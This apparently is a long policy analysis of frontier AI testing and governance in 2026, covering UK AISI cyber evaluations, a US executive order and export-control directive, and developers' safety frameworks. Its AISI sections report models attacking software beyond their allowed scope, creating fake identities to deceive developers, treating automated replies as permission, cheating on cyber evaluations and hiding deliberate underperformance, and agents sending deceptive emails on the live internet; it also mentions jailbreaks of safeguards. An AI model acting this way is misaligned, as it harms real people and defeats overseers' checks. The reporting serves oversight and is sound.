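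Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the two Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computation, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told *The Guardian*, as reported in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

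The models had several advantages that a real attacker might lack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. No human defenders were watching the network, and one important Windows protection, Credential Guard, was off because it worked badly in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. But AISI thinks the models could do better with improved supporting software, larger budgets or a human guide. The NCSC called the performance a significant step up, but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

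Two other AISI findings suggest that such scores often understate or distort what a model can do. First, raising the limit on how much computation a model may use during a test changes its measured capability, so whoever sets the limit partly determines the result. Second, in July 2026, AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a related weakness: when testers pushed Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without detection.

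### What was known about Astra, and when

AISI also tests whether a model stays within the limits of its instructions. Its testing of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of an outside test complicating a developer's own account.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September 2026. The system card it published that day described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and stronger at "staying within its authorized scope". OpenAI had evidence from a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

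AISI had tested Astra before that release and found the opposite pattern in a different setting, a simulated security test of whether models would attack software outside the agreed scope. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

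Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

AISI published its own account on 28 September, 25 days after the release began. In early September, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software security company Socket, had already discussed AISI's simulation alongside OpenAI's figures. OpenAI therefore very probably knew the main result when it released Astra, and specialists could learn of it within days. Most customers would have had to read well past the system card's summary to find it, or wait for AISI's account.

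Both sets of results can be accurate, because OpenAI mostly simulated ordinary coding work, while AISI gave the models a hacking task and tempting targets. AISI also switched off the classifiers that are supposed to block such attacks, and it acknowledged that Astra might have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. On 9 September OpenAI expanded the limitations in its card, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in every setting, as AISI's result illustrates.

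Events followed the same order with GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI tested a pre-release version, OpenAI released the model, and AISI published the Zero Energy results about two weeks later, on 1 December. The prime minister saw the results before the public did, according to the Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini* from TRT Haber. OpenAI replied that it had released the model with stricter protections against dangerous cyber requests and required extra security checks for wider access. AISI's result also supports OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" in cyber capability. Outsiders cannot tell whether AISI's findings changed the protections or arrived while OpenAI was preparing them.

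### When the test is the danger

Testing an unprotected model is itself risky. From 25 to 28 July 2026, AI agents in an AISI cyber evaluation acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts at two challenges, according to its technical paper, as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. Axios attributed 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

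In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack to solve its challenge. It opened an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real project to cooperate. Models in the evaluation also sent deceptive emails. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no resulting harm. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notified the people they had contacted. It later published a description of its security changes and a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved that way.

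This incident weakens the assumption that a dangerous model is automatically safe with a government tester. In this case, AISI also met a disclosure standard that it has no power to impose on anyone else.

### Publication, money and independence

AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests. According to the official notice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time its experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of defeating a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. The Trends Report deliberately made no policy recommendations. AISI publishes evidence and leaves others to decide whether a model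 should have been released, which probably makes companies more willing to cooperate.

The American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. By August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its reports, according to the Associated Press. The last joint assessment on AISI's list, from July, covers Kimi K3, a model that developers could already examine alongside leading American systems. In late November the news item on the centre's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, was still an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. The recent public work therefore concerned foreign models, while any findings about new American models stayed inside the government and the companies.

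Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the director's job after four days. White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by Tom's Hardware. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since been acting director.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials could now soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others hope that closer contact with the president will bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but only the first would be hard for the public to notice while the centre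 publishes nothing.

The centre needs more money. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget of roughly $80 million, although most of the leading developers are American. This limits how many specialists the centre can employ and how long they can spend on each model. It does not fully explain the centre's silence about its evaluations, since publishing a finished evaluation costs little.

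The centre also has duties that are in tension with neutral testing. According to its page, it is meant to evaluate dangerous capabilities, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments, and secure American dominance of international standards. A finding that an American model is unsafe could strengthen the case for the foreign rules that the centre is supposed to resist.

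### The dispute over British access

Despite its greater resources, AISI does not control the models it needs. At the start of September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations but did not give it to AISI. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, de Zoete acknowledged that AISI lacked the model but said the institute still had early access to some of the most capable systems, such as Astra.

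On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. The stated purpose was to ensure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official said this was "our policy with every new frontier model" from American companies. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

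The reason is somewhat persuasive, because if a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, a government will want to repair its own systems before anyone else, even an ally, tries the model. But AISI had tested Astra before its release only a few weeks earlier. Either American officials had already reviewed Astra, or the policy was newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

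According to the Greek outlet Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, the companies had to choose between withholding models from one of the world's best-resourced testers and displeasing the White House. Anthropic had already announced that it was coordinating with the American government to give more domestic and international partners access as soon as possible. It declined to comment on Politico's report. On the evidence so far, a request was enough to affect British testing, because AISI's access depended on the companies' consent, not on British law.

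On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced in a speech at Imperial College London that AISI would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him crediting weeks of talks with the American government and the developers, including a gathering hosted by King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland. Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV Profit, called the outcome a reversal of American policy. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. The government could therefore say that AISI had kept its access, while others could say it had regained it.

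Narayan named one model that AISI was testing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list all the models under test or say whether AISI had obtained Mythos 5.1. The Google example was limited evidence, because the reported American request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Better evidence came in December, when AISI published results for GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI confirmed that the institute had received an early version.

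He would not promise that the arrangement would last. He told Bloomberg that a country that relies on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### What voluntary testing gains and what it costs

One argument for voluntary testing is its speed. AISI was testing models within months of its creation, without waiting for legislation, and it can replace a test as soon as models outgrow it. Its evaluation of Astra's unsanctioned attacks drew on earlier incidents and had produced a result by the release on 3 September, less than six weeks after AISI's own agents had misbehaved. China's 2025 testing standard, by contrast, took most of its numbers from the document it replaced.

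AISI also has real expertise. It could build Zero Energy because it had specialists, a security contractor and the government's cyber agency working together. Few independent evaluators could assemble that group, and fewer could test in classified settings. A legal duty to test would not create these skills, although it might make them easier to fund.

The argument that voluntary testing preserves trust is harder to settle. De Zoete credits AISI's "trusted relationships" for its access to models that represent large jumps in capability. A company may be more willing to share a model without safeguards, explain how it works and fix flaws quickly if the tester cannot punish the company. But drug companies give the FDA full reports of their trials even though the agency can refuse to approve their products. A regulator can compel companies to provide documents and access, and companies that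 want approval have good reason to cooperate in other ways.

A tester that relies on invitations might also soften its findings so that developers keep inviting it. AISI's experience with OpenAI is some evidence against this. AISI published an embarrassing result about Astra in September, and OpenAI still gave it GPT-6.2 Astra before releasing that model in November. This one case shows that a developer will tolerate public criticism, but it does not show what AISI might have left out or how a company would react to a finding that threatened a launch.

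The stronger objection is that, after the test, the developer still decides whether to release the model. AISI found that Astra was more willing than its predecessors to attack outside targets, and OpenAI released it to customers anyway. That may have been reasonable, given the safeguards OpenAI added, but the company had a commercial interest in the decision. In his October speech, Narayan urged developers, "if you can't adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but his own government had no power to block a release.

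Narayan also announced amendments to a cyber security bill that, if Parliament passes them, would cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Such reports would help AISI design better tests, but they would come after something had gone wrong.

A British law requiring tests before release would give AISI a firmer claim to access models, but it would bind American developers only if they wanted to offer those models in Britain. Mythos 5.1 first went only to American organisations, so such a law would not have covered that release. To test the model early, AISI would still have needed Anthropic to share it and the US government not to object.

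## The White House review of frontier models in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary government review of the AI models best at hacking. The order gives no official the power to stop a release. But ten days later the Commerce Department used its export-control powers against two models that Anthropic had just released, and Anthropic took both offline worldwide. In this section, "release" means making a model available to anyone outside the developer and the US government, and "public release" means making it available to everyone.

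### The abandoned draft

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic offered the model only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme, so they could strengthen their defences first. The episode led the Trump administration, which had resisted AI regulation, to consider checks before release. Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible order, and an early unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

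On 21 May Trump rejected a draft order that would have given the government access to a model for 90 days. The order he signed twelve days later allows up to 30 days. The difference matters commercially because OpenAI's Astra followed GPT-5.6 Sol after 69 days, so a 90-day review could have lasted longer than Sol's time as the company's best model.

### What section 3 says

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which handles electronic intelligence) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to design the review.

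Under clause (a), the agencies must build a classified process for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not specify a score or describe the test. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they decide how much a developer learns about its own result. The test covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would not count as covered unless it also met the cyber threshold.

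The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, who works in the White House, and several others. The phrase could refer to setting the threshold or to designating a particular model. Tom's Hardware says the NSA sets the threshold, while Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* says the director has final authority over which models meet it. The director probably does both, since the order names no other official to make either decision.

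Under clause (b), developers may ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered, give it access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with it to choose the "trusted partners" that will receive the model early. In the order's text, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although news reports often described them as coming before the public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may then have the model before the public does.

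Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a ban, because it applies only to section 3, while section 5 leaves intact every power that the law already gives to a department. Under section 5, the order also creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer could not use the order to sue over a designation it thought was wrong.

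Section 3 sets no passing score and has no rule for what happens if reviewers find a serious danger. When the access period ends, the developer may release the model regardless of the findings. On paper, the review is a form of voluntary testing, except that officials also help choose the first customers.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and limited Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive security work.

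According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. The directive was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which Bloomberg saw and described in a report carried by The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, or face civil and criminal penalties. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Americans could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched them off for everyone.

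The letter gave no reason. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Whether this was dangerous is disputed. Anthropic found that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, also saw no risk beyond what other publicly available models already posed (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

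The restriction may have had another reason. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic says officials never raised this concern. If the report is right, it would explain why the restriction targeted foreigners even though Americans can use a jailbreak just as well.

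The NSA's benchmark might not have caught the problem. It measures what a model can do, and Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5. The dispute was about whether Fable 5's safeguards prevented users from accessing those abilities.

### The legal basis of the directive

Lutnick's letter cited two provisions, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. Under section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department can temporarily restrict "emerging" or "foundational" technologies that national security depends on. The Export Administration Regulations, in section 744.22(b), let it tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers call this notice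 an "is-informed letter".

Both powers exist, but the department used them in new ways. An earlier rule had covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. The department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, is not an export. Anthropic's customers use its models remotely. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked that power. The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, while the letter covered every foreigner.

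The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Hoefer is more concerned about the method, because a series of letters to individual companies can gradually become a rule that nobody has debated, whereas public rulemaking lets affected people comment before a rule takes effect.

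One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's statutory authority. Lutnick withdrew the restrictions 18 days after imposing them. Courts rarely rule on an order that no longer applies, so the question of the department's authority may remain undecided.

### How the restrictions ended

Lutnick began with Mythos 5. *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that he wrote in a letter of 26 June that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for some partners to use it. The letter exempted those partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement. More than 100 American organisations and government agencies qualified, according to *Власти США полностью разблокировали доступ к ИИ-моделям Anthropic*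 (Mail.ru, citing CNBC).

Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had the stronger safeguards. Officials could check a list of about 100 organisations but not the general public, which helps explain the decision.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the restrictions on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In his letter, he credited the company with working closely with officials to deal with the risks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US gov't lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, Anthropic says*. He explained the decision more vaguely on X, describing two weeks of work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

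Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. It also said that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why their failure justified a worldwide restriction. The new classifier also passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which, in Anthropic's own tests, could find the same vulnerabilities. If those tests were right, the change probably did little to limit what a determined user could get from the company.

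Anthropic also promised to give designated officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common voluntary standard. Neither side has disclosed whether the withdrawal depended on these promises or what test the department used to decide that the risk had become acceptable.

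Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a way to score jailbreaks. The score would depend on how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work it requires and how easily others could find it. On 12 June, the government had no such agreed scale for deciding when a jailbreak was serious enough to justify intervention.

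### The restricted release of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-5.6 Sol without any legal order. Before the launch, it showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities. At their request, it began on 26 June with a limited preview for partners whose participation it had told the government about. O'Brien reported roughly 20 customers, none of whom OpenAI had named. The government approved them one at a time, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026).

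OpenAI complied, but wrote in its announcement that government control over access should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users and developers.

Quartz (2026) reported that CAISI evaluated Sol and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Officials had taken notice of Sol's abilities in biology and coding as well as hacking, so the review already went beyond the cyber benchmark in the order. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

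| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public | A few Glasswing partners | Not yet released |
| 12 June | Offline | Offline | Not yet released |
| 26 June | Offline | Over 100 US organisations and agencies | About 20 approved customers |
| 1 July | Public | Selected partners | Approved customers |
| 9 July | Public | Selected partners | Public |

The delay was short, at thirteen days, but the order did not provide for government approval of each customer. It allowed a developer to "collaborate" with the government in choosing partners. The voluntary framework that was supposed to govern such reviews did not yet exist.

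### Who counts as a trusted partner

The order does not define "trusted partner". Clause (b) gives only the purpose of early access, which is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Section 2 directs officials to help operators such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain covered models "where appropriate", but does not describe them as trusted partners. By July the phrase could refer to the members of Glasswing, the organisations in Lutnick's letter, the first customers for Sol or the members of OpenAI's early-access programme, Daybreak.

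*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report of 17 July, based on two unnamed people, that the administration was now deciding who could join Glasswing and Daybreak. The administration did this through a programme called Gold Eagle, and the White House maintained that participation was voluntary. It may be that a developer could decline to join but, once it joined, had to accept the government's choice of partners.

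Anthropic's experience suggests that officials still had influence even without a legal restriction. On 30 June, after the export controls had ended, the company was still coordinating with the government over whether more domestic and foreign partners could have Mythos 5.

Without published criteria, a hospital or software company cannot know why it lacks access or how to qualify. Secret criteria also make favouritism hard to detect. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use the selection of partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were deciding "company by company" without a law, a process or oversight.

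### A framework that nobody published

A White House official confirmed that the agencies had finished the framework by the deadline but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and the White House did not publish the framework itself, although it was unclassified.

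The plan would exempt lower-cost "open" models, which anyone can download, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). This detail emerged from a meeting with technology companies on 4 August. The exemption would spare developers with small budgets. But a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, so the exemption would be risky if a lower-cost open model became good at hacking. The public does not know what the cost limit is or whether a high benchmark score would override it.

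On 10 September CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished. A coalition of groups from the left and the right had called for its release, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that secrecy favoured the largest companies, which had read the rules when most open-source developers had not. A smaller developer can ask the government whether its model is covered, but it cannot plan a release around the rules without seeing them.

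The administration's practice kept changing. In September it asked for new models to be withheld from Britain's testing institute, a condition that does not appear in the order. On 29 September six companies signed a separate voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls and outside audits. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) still found no public definition of a covered frontier model and no established criteria for trusted partners.

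### One official with two roles

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy organisation, objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the test is badly designed or the threshold is too high, nobody outside the process has the access and expertise to notice.

NHTSA combines the same roles for cars, but its standards are public and carmakers can challenge them in court. Combining the roles is much riskier when the standard is secret and the order provides no appeal.

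FAS proposes using outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres, which do technical work for the government under long-term agreements. Its candidates include MITRE's national security centre, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's programme for authorising cloud services. NIST, the standards agency, would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

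These centres do not depend on developers' money and already have secure facilities, but they work under contracts with the Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs. They would therefore be more independent of the developers than of the official whose test they were checking. They could still catch technical errors, but the public would have to take their findings on trust unless the government published a summary. Adding another assessor would take up part of a 30-day review, which FAS considers manageable. The partner criteria would be easier to adopt, because NIST could publish them without revealing anything about the benchmark.

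### The case for secrecy and speed

Officials have mostly defended the policy in general terms. On 30 June, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared frontier models' capabilities to nuclear weapons. If he is right, there are good reasons to classify the benchmark. A detailed hacking test could show attackers which skills to look for in a model, and a developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. These reasons do not justify withholding the unclassified framework, because an attacker would learn very little from a review timetable or a list of qualifications for partners.

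The case for speed is stronger, because people can misuse a model on the day of its release, while a public rulemaking can take months or years. Early access also gives defenders time to fix flaws, and the order creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate that work. Victoria Espinel, head of the industry group Business Software Alliance, praised the order's "voluntary and phased approach" partly because it would put critical infrastructure first, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*.

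But acting quickly has drawbacks. Because the June directive took effect at once, Anthropic had no time to build a nationality check, and American users whom the government had not meant to restrict lost access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review period might be too short to identify some risks, and that sensitive details about models could make federal systems a target for attackers. It also noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

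### When a voluntary review becomes compulsory

A review is voluntary in practice only if a developer can refuse it without risking serious harm to its business. The government has at least two ways to cause such harm without relying on the order.

One source of pressure on developers is the government's other legal powers. Clause (c) rules out mandatory licensing under section 3, but ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different law to impose a licence requirement on a single company. It did so within three days of a release and gave no reason. Any developer that declines a White House request has to consider that the department could do this again.

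The administration can also put pressure on developers through procurement. The Defense Department had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company raised ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI in war. The designation bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology. Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic sued. The dispute showed other developers that the administration would use its buying power against an AI company, though it was not about pre-release testing.

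Fear of a ban is harder to measure. OpenAI limited Sol to approved customers exactly two weeks after the directive against Anthropic. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so losing a flagship model overnight would have been especially damaging. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since it gave its own reasons for a phased release, including uncertainty about what Sol could do when combined with other tools. Still, the legal analysis of the order on Mondaq had already suggested that participation could be close to mandatory in practice.

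The directive came even though Anthropic had been working with officials on the approach behind the order and the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. It was probably not a punishment for refusing a review. But if a release can still be banned after a review, developers have reason to agree to the government's later requests as well. Anthropic's position is that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

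No developer openly refused in any of these episodes, so nobody knows what would happen to one that did. For the leading American companies, the review was probably compulsory in practice by July 2026. Foreign developers were under much less pressure. The Chinese company behind Kimi K2.7 does not depend on Pentagon contracts, and American export controls do little to restrict a model that a company trains and publishes abroad.

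## Thresholds that AI developers set for themselves

The leading American developers have also written their own rules for holding back a model. Each set of rules, which they call a safety framework, sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards. In this section, "release" means making a model available to anyone outside its developer, and "broad release" means making it available to ordinary customers.

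Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind followed with the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Days later, at the AI summit in Seoul, these companies and others promised governments that they would publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risks, a practice the three had already begun. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with rules on accountability and on updating their policies. Only eight of them have conditions for halting development.

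### How a framework works

Anthropic's rule on chemical and biological weapons is a typical example. It comes from version 3.4 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

1. *Capability.* The company names something a model might do that could lead to a catastrophe, in this case helping people to make chemical or biological weapons.
2. *Threshold.* It describes how much of that ability calls for action. This threshold begins where a model can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such a weapon.
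3. *Test.* Staff evaluate the model and argue from the results whether it has crossed the threshold.
4. *Safeguard.* Crossing it calls for specific protections. Anthropic uses classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, exempts only trusted users from them, pays outsiders who find jailbreaks and guards the model's weights against theft.
5. *Decision.* The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether work on the model goes ahead.
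6. *Publication.* Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with some redactions, and system cards for individual models.
7. *Amendment.* The chief executive and the officer propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that helps to choose its directors.

The loosest part of a developer-set threshold is the test for whether a model has crossed it. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped fixing its evaluations in advance, because they could miss new risks and soon went out of date. Its current policy still does not specify which evaluations will determine whether a threshold has been crossed. This lets staff use the best available test, but it also means that the same people choose the evidence and judge it. In China, by contrast, a provider knows before testing begins that 90% of the answers must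 pass.

### Three frameworks compared

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is based on "critical capability levels". Google DeepMind (2025) added "tracked capability levels" in some domains in an April 2026 update. According to ConductAtlas, a site that follows changes in companies' terms, an internal body at Google DeepMind must approve a safety case, a documented argument that the risks are acceptable, before a model's broad release.

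| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical capabilities; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Misuse, including cyberattacks; misalignment and automated AI research |
| What a threshold triggers | Planned safeguards, and a delay in a few defined situations | Safeguards before release, and at Critical during development too | Safeguards, and a safety case before broad release |
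| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | An internal governance body |
| Who may change the rule | The board, after consulting the Trust | Company leadership, advised by the same safety group | The company |
| Allowance for rivals | Promises its own plans, and only recommends stricter measures for the whole industry | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards | Notes that its security measures work fully only if the industry adopts them |

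Anthropic's list has no separate threshold for hacking, so a model that was exceptional only at hacking would cross a threshold at OpenAI but none at Anthropic. Anthropic still restricted Mythos Preview, whose hacking skills led to the White House review. A company can therefore be cautious where its framework has no rule, but outsiders then have no written standard for judging that decision.

OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said its revision strengthened the requirements behind this phrase. A critic replied in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the text sets no level of assurance for the safeguards and so commits the company to little. In *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, AiNews interpreted the clause on rivals in the table as a response to competitive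 pressure.

Google's framework has a similar weakness. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, considers the April update an improvement overall but calls its new governance section thin and finds little external accountability. The April update was also the only version that Google DeepMind published without a press release.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

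A model meets the threshold for Critical cyber capability in OpenAI's framework if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Staff had come to that conclusion the night before, after several days of evaluations, according to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the framework, a Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI applied this rule while still unsure whether Astra was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, let other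 work continue, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in and the finding about Astra as the two reasons for strengthening containment at every stage of training.

On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the threshold. The definition calls for "many" systems, but the hardened targets in OpenAI's expert tests were one browser and one operating system. Although the company could have argued that the model fell short, it chose the interpretation that was stricter on itself.

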